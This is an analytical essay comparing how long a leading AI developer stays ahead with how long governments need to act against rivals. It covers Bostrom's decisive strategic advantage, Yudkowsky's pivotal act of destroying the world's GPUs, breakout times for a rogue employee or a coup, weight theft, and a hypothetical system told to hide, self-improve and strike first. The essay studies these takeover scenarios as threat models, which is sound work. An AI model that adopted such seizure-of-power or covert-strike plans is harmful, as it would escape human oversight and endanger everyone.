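# Can governments decide before a first-mover AI lead runs out?

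## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One is usually ahead, and the others catch up some time later. Researchers who worry about catastrophic accidents ask what happens if this pattern still holds when AI systems can do irreversible harm. The leading developer might build such a system and keep it under control, so that it does what its operators intend, but the next developer may be less careful or less lucky. If someone has to stop or restrain the next developer, and only a government may lawfully do so, the government must act before that developer catches up.

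The question compares how long the front developer stays ahead with how long a state takes to act. The *lead* is the number of months a named follower needs to reach the front developer's current capability. The *window* opens when the leader's AI becomes able to support action against rivals and closes when a rival reaches the same capability. This support can range from finding weaknesses in a rival's networks to helping diplomats check whether the other side is keeping an agreement.

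The question goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks in its fifth chapter whether a single AI project could dictate the future. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) explains his answer that the leading project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority for complete world domination, if the gap between it and the next project were wide enough. A faster rise in capability would widen the gap, so Bostrom compares the lags in past technology races with the possible speed of an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research.

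The same guide includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. This is a serious objection to the idea that a company could take over the world. It is a weaker objection to the more modest idea that a government, which already has courts, spies and armed forces, could use a temporary AI lead to hold back particular projects.

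### Why one controllable AI does not settle the matter

A developer's control over its own AI system does not extend to the system the next developer builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. It argues that weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system, because the specialised chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. Yudkowsky supposes that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can; in other passages the next developer arrives after six months. He gives no measurements for these figures, but his argument depends only on the interval being limited. He adds that if every powerful actor held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware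 and software stopped worldwide.

Building something weak and harmless does not help either. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing about the laboratory that catches up six months later. He concludes that the first holder must carry out a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents others from building dangerous AI. His stock example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI. He says that this would take slightly more power than is required, and that he does not advocate it.

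A controllable AI might protect the world without stopping anybody, for instance by repairing software faster than hostile systems can exploit it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that if defensive AI shifted the balance far enough in key domains, the world would depend less on pauses and other measures that are hard to coordinate. It also says the main obstacle is that a defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-behaved AIs to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because they would lack resources and partly because people would not trust them enough. The prospects for defence may well differ between, say, computer security and biology. If defence does turn out to be good enough, the timing question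 becomes much less urgent.

Others reject the starting assumption. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that today's engineers do not understand enough to change this. On that view, the leader cannot rely on its own AI, and rushing to be first only makes the accident happen sooner. Comparing the length of the lead with the time governments need to decide therefore matters only if the first powerful system is controllable and later ones may not be.

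### Why action against rivals would need a state

The possible actions range from diplomatic pressure through legal orders and sabotage to military force. A company cannot take most of these actions, since it has no power to sign a treaty, impose sanctions or order a competitor to stop work. With a sufficiently capable AI, however, it might be able to break into a competitor's computers.

Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in the United States under the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and so is attempting it. Subsection (f) makes an exception for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The same intrusion can therefore be an offence when a company's engineers carry it out and lawful under this statute when an intelligence agency does. But the exception does not itself grant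 authority, so the agency must get authorisation elsewhere, which takes time.

The law is more restrictive across borders. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against one another. Customary law recognises a right of self-defence before an attack, but only when the attack is imminent and inevitable. If an attack is merely possible, a state probably cannot strike first, according to Justia's *Use of Force Under International Law*. Stopping a foreign AI project that is still months from completion would be *preventive action*, meaning action against a danger expected later rather than an attack that is under way or imminent. The UN Security Council can authorise collective force against a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto it. A government that wanted to use force would therefore face a contested political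 choice at the highest level, with little settled law to rely on.

The question of whether governments can decide in time applies to an AI that could help a state to act but could not replace it. Yudkowsky's scenario involves a stronger AI, so powerful that its developer would hardly need permission. If an AI could overpower every government, it would not matter how long they took to decide. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, an essay against plans to act without permission in this way, calls the arguments for them flawed and says that such plans harm the institutions that adopt them. A reader in the essay's discussion asks what the successful team is supposed to do the next day, when every government on Earth regards it as an enemy.

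There is some reason to expect that weaker kind first. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale argues that systems descended from today's language models would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, because they need lengthy training. Earlier theorists imagined hours to weeks. At that slower pace, several projects might advance together, none with a massive lead.

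### The timing test

The state's side of the comparison has three parts. *Recognition time* runs from an event until the people who must decide know of it and accept that it calls for a decision. *Decision time* runs from recognition to a binding authorisation. *Execution time* runs from the authorisation until the action has its effect. The state acts in time if

recognition time + decision time + execution time < window

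with all three counted from the moment the window opens. A government that has followed the matter closely beforehand may have some of the recognition behind it by then.

Recognition is easy to underrate, because a leader may hear a warning long before he accepts it. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, expects that authorities could easily find very large projects but might miss small ones that their founders kept secret from the start. They might also overlook visible research if firms and academics resisted the idea that it was dangerous. The problem would remain even if the government owned the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government runs AGI development itself, and the first of its seven safety features is "information escalation", a set of reporting requirements, which suggests that important news might not reach the top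 without them.

Decision time covers what happens next. In a large state, that includes the *interagency process*, in which committees of ministries, armed forces and intelligence services agree on advice before a head of government decides. Decision time ends only with a binding authorisation, not with a speech or a leaked preference. Leaders can move quickly in an acute crisis (the usual example is the Cuban missile crisis), but they may not see a rival's progress in a data centre as one.

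How long execution takes depends on the instrument. A legal order takes effect when the laboratory complies, while sabotage requires access to a guarded target. Pimpale uses a related measure, "breakout time", for how long an actor would have to control a superintelligent AI in order to win, and asks whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for a military coup. Those actors need nobody's permission, so they only have to get through execution, while a government must also get through the other two periods. An action that only sets a rival back does not solve the problem, but it does delay the closing of the window.

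On the other side of the inequality stands the window, and it is a mistake to put the lead there. A developer may reach a dangerous level of capability well before its AI is of any use against rivals. Its staff must first establish that they really control the system, which takes part of the lead: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), which argues for keeping an American advantage, remarks that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Then somebody has to fit the system to the task. Critics whose objections Pimpale collects point out that a new weapon may need large amounts of power, physical experiments and slow integration into existing forces, however clever its designer. So, roughly,

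window = lead − time needed to make the AI usable for action

In a hypothetical case, a lead lasts eight months and testing and adaptation take the first three, which leaves a window of five. A government needs one month to recognise the situation, two to decide and three to act, for a total of six. Because those six months start only when the window opens, the government finishes at the end of the ninth month, one month after the rival has caught up, even though six months is shorter than the full lead. If testing and adaptation had taken nine months, there would have been no window.

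The lead in this formula is also measured at the dangerous level of capability. Today's lead is only a guide to it, because the gap could grow or shrink once AI systems do much of the research.

The first mover has a separate lead over each follower. Another laboratory in the same country may be close behind, but it is subject to that country's courts and regulators, and a legal order might stop it. A foreign laboratory may be further back but harder to stop, because the state would have to use diplomacy, sabotage or force, which more people must approve and which can provoke retaliation. Anyone can download and modify openly released models, nobody can recall the copies, and there is no single organisation that a government could order to stop. Yudkowsky warns that stopping one large laboratory would leave "some eager open-source collaborative" to do the damage a year later. The window and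 the state's three times therefore differ for each follower, so a state that passes the test against the nearest rival may still fail it against another.

### Too slow, or unwilling?

A government could also have ample time and still do nothing. A familiar pessimistic argument in AI safety is that we should expect this, even if developers solve the control problem and the first powerful systems follow their operators' instructions. If capability grows over months or years, the first such system could not disarm its rivals all at once. It would have to break into rival projects to sabotage them, then keep up elaborate surveillance to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve for it. A government would be more likely to try, but the danger of escalation would also be greater. In this argument, nobody acts, the number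 of powerful and obedient systems grows, and eventually one owner tells his system to hide, improve itself and strike first.

The argument has a weakness. If whoever strikes first wins, the original holder could have struck and won. If the original holder could not have done so, a later attacker should find it difficult too. The best reply is probably that the two would accept different levels of harm, since an owner who does not mind killing millions has options that a cautious government would refuse. If there are only a few holders and they have similar values, they might also restrain newcomers together. But none of this depends on how fast a government can decide. Fear of escalation would stop a government with a window of ten years just as it would stop one with a window of ten weeks.

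Writers disagree about whether an actor must be willing to use a decisive strategic advantage to count as having one. Bostrom distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it, and he thinks a superintelligent AI is more likely to use one than a human group is. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has the advantage only if it also has the "plausible political will" to halt everyone else, because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. That definition is sensible for asking who might dominate the world. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for asking whether governments can decide in time, because slowness and unwillingness need different remedies. Earlier warning and prepared orders can help a government that is too slow, but they do little for one that has considered the risks and declined to act, which may be the right decision.

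Unwillingness and slowness are hard to tell apart in practice. A reluctant government can ask for another study instead of refusing, and a willing one that runs out of time leaves the same record of inaction. The useful test is whether the government would have authorised the action if it had had another six months. Data on decision times have a similar problem. Decision time ends with an authorisation, so a refusal has no decision time, and any collection of authorised actions leaves out governments that considered acting and dropped the idea. An average from such a collection estimates how long states need when they are willing to act, but not how often they are willing.

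## How long does the leading developer stay ahead today?

Researchers usually measure an AI lead by comparing test scores. They take the follower's best model, look up when the leader first had a model that scored as well, and count the months from that date to the follower's release. The result depends on which tests they choose and on how close two scores must be to count as equal. For one Chinese model from July 2026, one analyst calculated a lag of about one and a half months on one index and about five months on another.

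### From scores to months

Most of these estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. A plain average would favour any model that had only taken easy tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the index avoids this. Every benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. Then

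expected score = f(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where f climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. A model therefore does not need to have taken every test, although it needs at least four. The points have no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to those two.

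Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. Moonshot was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

The difference in points gives a rough check on the lag in days. When K2.6 came out, the best American model in the table was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, about 6.1 points higher. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 6.1 points correspond to a little over five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, which raised the estimate based on points to more than six and a half months, while the count of days grew only from 153 to 156.

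This happens because the count of days measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position, which nobody can measure until the follower gets there. The two figures are the same if both sides advance at the same steady pace. After a sudden jump by the leader, the count of days is probably too short.

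Comparing a single pair of models also gives weak evidence. The 90% confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, rose from 144.60 to 146.46 between two editions of its table, although the model had not changed. That difference is equivalent to about a month and a half of progress. Averages over many days and models are more reliable.

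### One developer against another

Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top place on the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. From then until Lee published his count at the start of July 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

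Lee's figure of seven weeks is too short as an estimate of a company's lead, because Lee counts a change of leader whenever a new model takes first place, even if it comes from the same company, as when OpenAI followed o1-mini with o1 in December 2024. By the dates in Epoch AI's list of record models, OpenAI held first place for 200 days, from 12 September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025.

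Such a long stretch seems to be the exception. In the May 2026 table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored within half a point of one another. The uncertainty in each score was far larger than that, so the order of the three companies was close to arbitrary. A government that wanted to act before the second American laboratory caught up with the first might have had weeks, or no time at all.

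### Closed models against open ones

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The gap was three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

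Edwards and Emberson refit the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and they count an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these runs. When they instead require the open model to have a higher central estimate, the lag rises from four months to six. They also report an average gap of eight points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. All of these figures describe the same models over the same five months. The lenient 5% rule is useful for estimating how soon an open model might plausibly have caught up, but six months seems better as a best guess.

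Newer measurements of particular skills are at the long end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-assembled furniture (September 2026).

### The United States against China

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model with the American record on each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and four months at its narrowest. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so this comparison and the one between open and closed models largely describe the same followers. Their different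 rules and periods probably explain most of the difference between the seven-month gap here and the four-month gap between open and closed models.

Estimates from late 2026 are similar. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and the newsletter ChinaTalk (December 2026) gives six to seven for released models. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang writes that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026) puts the gap at three to six months and suggests it could grow to about nine as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. These are not independent measurements. ChinaTalk takes its starting point from Epoch AI, and Wang does not explain where his range comes from.

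Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* on 22 July that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 six days earlier. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. But those benchmarks included no cyber or biology tests and no demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

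scaling01 measured K3's position in several ways. The forward-looking rows estimate how long Chinese developers will need to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, counted from its launch on 7 April 2026.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
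| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, Moonshot's own ECI trend | 8.6 (range 7.1 to 10.6) |
| Forward-looking, trend of all leading Chinese models | 11 (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

Short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. In the forward-looking rows, Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's internal version of the index, and the K3 score was preliminary.

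Later evidence supports the longer figures. In late 2026, more than six months after the launch of Mythos Preview, 80,000 Hours was still expecting a Chinese equivalent "within months". Tom's Hardware reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, which accounts for part of the drop. Even so, the estimate of a few weeks seems to result from one release and a favourable choice of benchmarks.

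### How far behind would China be on its own?

Chinese developers stay this close partly through *fast following*, which means keeping up with a leader by using its published ideas, its models' outputs or its stolen secrets. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months.

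ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. The estimate relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that starts with computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the institute expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, using evidence that includes experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap observed on the index.

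Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so each doubling should be worth roughly the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth 3.25 months:

lead without distillation ≈ 3.25 months × log₂(ratio of computing power)

Under this formula, winning back half the lead is worth two doublings, or a fourfold increase. This fits 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

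The formula's estimate of the lead also depends heavily on the ratio. Wang puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. He may be comparing whole countries rather than leading laboratories, but a ratio of seven would give a lead of only about nine months. Distillation would then account for two or three months of catching up instead of six.

ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is, if anything, larger than 6.5 months. A laboratory that waits can buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply, and it learns which research ideas worked. Chinese engineers may simply get more out of each chip, but ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and that Chinese efficiency tricks also reach American laboratories. This reply seems broadly right, but it does not show how large the effect is, and ChinaTalk itself calls the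 evidence on distillation scarce.

The 13-to-14-month gap without American help is a model estimate, and nobody has observed a leading Chinese laboratory working without that help. If the help stopped tomorrow, the gap would presumably widen gradually rather than jump to 13 months, because Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but a laboratory's own staff have them earlier. Citing Anthropic's documentation, scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. That launch was limited to selected partners. The public first got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after employees got access to Mythos Preview. Employees may have used an earlier version in February, so these intervals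 are upper estimates.

ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for such release delays, because Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly. That would raise the lead from six or seven months to eight or nine. The two months are a personal estimate, though the Mythos dates make it look reasonable. The extra time is of little use to a government that learns of a model only when the public does, because it has passed before the government starts deliberating.

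The followers' scores may also be too high. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose problems developers have not seen, plausibly because the developers of open models tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is. Most of the known errors make the measured lead too short, but doubling every published figure would go too far.

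### A lead in one skill

Action against a rival's computers would depend more on cyber skills than on a general score. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests these skills directly, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated attack.

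GLM-5.2 was four months behind on one kind of hacking and nearly seven on another. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind on the general Artificial Analysis Index. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Its figure for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The comparison did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI reported a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, which suggests that the narrowing did not continue.

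None of these leads is in AI that could disarm rivals. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a foreign AI project would have defenders and reason to expect an attack. The present difference in ability is also fairly modest. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lead of six to nine months means the leader's AI can handle tasks roughly three to five times as long as the follower's can. This is a large commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how it would let one side shut down the other's laboratories.

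Equal scores also don't make two developers equally powerful. The one with more chips can run more copies of its model, and run them faster, so part of the leader's advantage would remain after a rival's model matched its score. But that advantage offers little protection against an accident, since a careless developer might need only one copy of a sufficiently capable system to cause one.

There is no agreement on how long a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer.

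## Would the lead grow or shrink once AI does the research?

Developers built today's leads of roughly six to nine months while people still directed most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, progress could become several times faster. The lead would shrink if leader and follower sped up together, because the follower would cover the remaining distance sooner, but it would grow if only the leader sped up.

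### Why the same lead could matter more

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed and estimated how many months the second country took to match the first.

| Technology | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
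| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. Six famous races between the same two countries are weak evidence for that, and none involved software. His closest parallel to AI is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The British kept this lead for several years, although it was purely mathematical and no factory or scarce material protected it.

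Bostrom then compared these lags with the possible length of a *takeoff*, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A project with a lead of a few months would finish a fast takeoff before the next project had begun its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects would advance together, and in a moderate one either outcome would be possible.

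He thought a slow takeoff improbable, for a reason he expressed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Once the AI supplies most of the design effort, every improvement also increases the effort that goes into the next one. In his illustration, a system has been doubling in capability every 18 months. When it contributes as much design effort as everyone outside, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system has improved a thousandfold. But the illustration assumes that improvements keep getting easier as the system gets better, whereas in most fields of research they get harder.

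In another of his examples, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three very fast ones, and the front project starts six months before its rival. It reaches superintelligence when the rival still has three slow months to go before its own fast phase. The gap in capability is then enormous, yet the rival still reaches superintelligence six months after the leader. Faster progress makes those six months far more valuable to the leader, but it gives a government no more time to act before the rival arrives.

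Bostrom also suggested that the lead itself might lengthen, because a developer who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. If so, fast following works well over a gap of six months but less well over two years.

### Can a lead grow without a sudden explosion?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could get far ahead even if progress is gradual, though many who expect such progress conclude otherwise. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project gains the ability to dominate at 30% or more. He did not assume that the project would use this ability to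 take over, and suggested it might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

He begins with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in the past. Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison in *Situational Awareness*, using the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

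Both comparisons involve states that had already built the better weapons and trained people to use them. An AI company 30 years ahead in software would have no fleet, and it would still need factories, or a government that had them. Kokotajlo's estimate of the lead is also generous. In his scenario the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years. Perhaps he assumed that progress would be faster still by then.

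The more useful part of his essay explains how one project can pull ahead even though the rest of the world produces more ideas. Every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, while the leader keeps 10 to itself and the runner-up keeps 8. After one year the leader has 110 ideas and the runner-up has 108, and after two years they have 220 and 216. The gap keeps growing even though the leader supplies less than a tenth of the total. It grows faster if ideas also help produce more ideas.

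This works only if the leader keeps its secrets and can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo expected both. He argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with the research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. As for money, investors had already funded AI companies through years of losses.

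Christiano, by contrast, thinks a small group that keeps its technology to itself will fall behind. In the guest section of Katja Grace's reading guide, he writes that such a group will usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. The income buys computing power and further research. In a boom driven by AI, investors who could afford to fund a secretive project one year might be too poor the next to keep up with firms that had sold their products and reinvested the proceeds. Kokotajlo later accepted much of this point about funding, but answered that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the revenue on a single secretive project. The government would then at least know early how far the project had got.

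A company could also try to get both advantages by selling access to its AI while keeping the methods secret, as search engines do with their algorithms. Distillation has since shown the limits of this approach, because it needs only the AI's answers, which software can collect by the million. So Kokotajlo's assumption that leaks would stay at roughly their old speed looks like the weakest part of his case, and he was not very confident in it himself.

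### A toy model

This calculation uses invented speeds and is not a forecast, but it shows how much depends on the follower. Progress is measured in months of work at today's pace. The follower is 6.5 months behind when the leader's research becomes five times as fast. Three months later, the leader has made 15 months' worth of progress, and its AI crosses the threshold at which an uncontrolled system would be dangerous. On the day the leader speeds up, the follower is 21.5 months' worth of progress (6.5 plus 15) from the same threshold.

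If the follower also becomes five times as fast on that day, it needs 4.3 months and crosses 1.3 months after the leader. If it never speeds up, it needs 21.5 months and crosses 18.5 months after the leader. If it speeds up only when its own AI reaches the level at which the leader's research sped up, it takes 6.5 months to reach that level and three more to cross, so the lead stays at 6.5 months.

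| When the follower speeds up | Lead at the threshold | Leader's further progress by the time the follower crosses |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 1.3 months | 6.5 months' worth |
| At the same capability as the leader | 6.5 months | 32.5 months' worth |
| Never | 18.5 months | 92.5 months' worth |

The last column assumes that the leader continues at five times today's pace after crossing the threshold. This extra progress does not delay the follower, but it makes the leader stronger in the meantime, perhaps enough to do things that were impossible at the threshold. An explosion that begins after the crossing therefore helps a government that has a plan and lacks the means to carry it out, but not one that is still deliberating.

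If the follower speeds up on the same day as the leader but by a different factor, the lead at the threshold is

lead = (6.5 + 3 × (5 − s)) ÷ s

where s is the follower's speed as a multiple of today's. A follower that merely doubles its pace arrives 7.75 months after the leader. At about 2.3 times today's pace the lead stays at 6.5 months, and at any higher speed it shrinks. So the follower can keep the lead from growing with less than half of the leader's acceleration.

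The shortest lead in the table, 1.3 months, may leave almost no window. If the leader's staff need a month to establish that they control their AI, they have about nine days left. Aschenbrenner suggests that a careful developer might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to get better safety assurances. A lead of 6.5 months would just cover that pause, but a developer with a lead of 1.3 months would fall well behind its rival.

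### What sets the follower's speed

Computing power probably matters most, because AI researchers would run on the same chips that train models and run experiments. With the 16-fold advantage that the Institute for Progress estimates, leading American laboratories could run about 16 times as many AI researchers as Chinese ones, given equally good models. Their research would speed up by less than 16 times, since many researchers working at once get in one another's way and duplicate work. But a Chinese laboratory with the same AI would probably speed up less than an American one.

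Another American laboratory would not have this handicap. Its chips and AI are nearly as good as the leader's, so both laboratories would probably speed up at about the same time. Grace points out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly. The lead over a domestic rival is therefore the most likely to shrink to a few weeks.

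How much chips matter depends on what limits research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training runs that never reached a product. If experiments are the bottleneck, cleverer AI researchers would mostly wait for results. No developer would then speed up fivefold, and their ranking would depend largely on how many chips they own. If good researchers can get by with fewer experiments, better AI helps more, and a leader in software could pull far ahead of the others. One study the paper reviews tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

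Secrecy affects when the follower speeds up. A laboratory that sells its best AI to everyone gives its rivals a research assistant as good as its own. If it keeps the model inside the company, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for some weeks, only its own researchers benefit. This would become more tempting as the model became more useful for research. But a laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model and consider it self-evident that it already operates for individual AI firms. This supports Christiano's point about trade, although the leader may also get richer faster than its customers catch up.

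Theft could suddenly erase the lead. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who copies the file has the leader's AI without having done the research. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories were trivially easy for China to infiltrate. He argued that a thief who stole an automated researcher could start their own intelligence explosion, and might even overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions.

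Under the assumptions of the calculation above, a follower that steals the leader's AI on the day the leader speeds up has the same amount of progress left to make as the leader, 15 months' worth at today's pace. With fewer chips than the leader, it might manage only twice that pace, and it would then cross the threshold 4.5 months after the leader. If it instead steals the model that has already crossed the threshold, the lead ends as soon as the follower can run the copy. That might take a while, since the leader may have written its software for different hardware and its engineers know tricks that are not in the files. But learning to use a finished model should take much less time than inventing it.

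### Diminishing returns

Even a leader that keeps its secrets may find that the acceleration fizzles out. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training chips. They describe the strength of each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Leaving aside the economic loop, the condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

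return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

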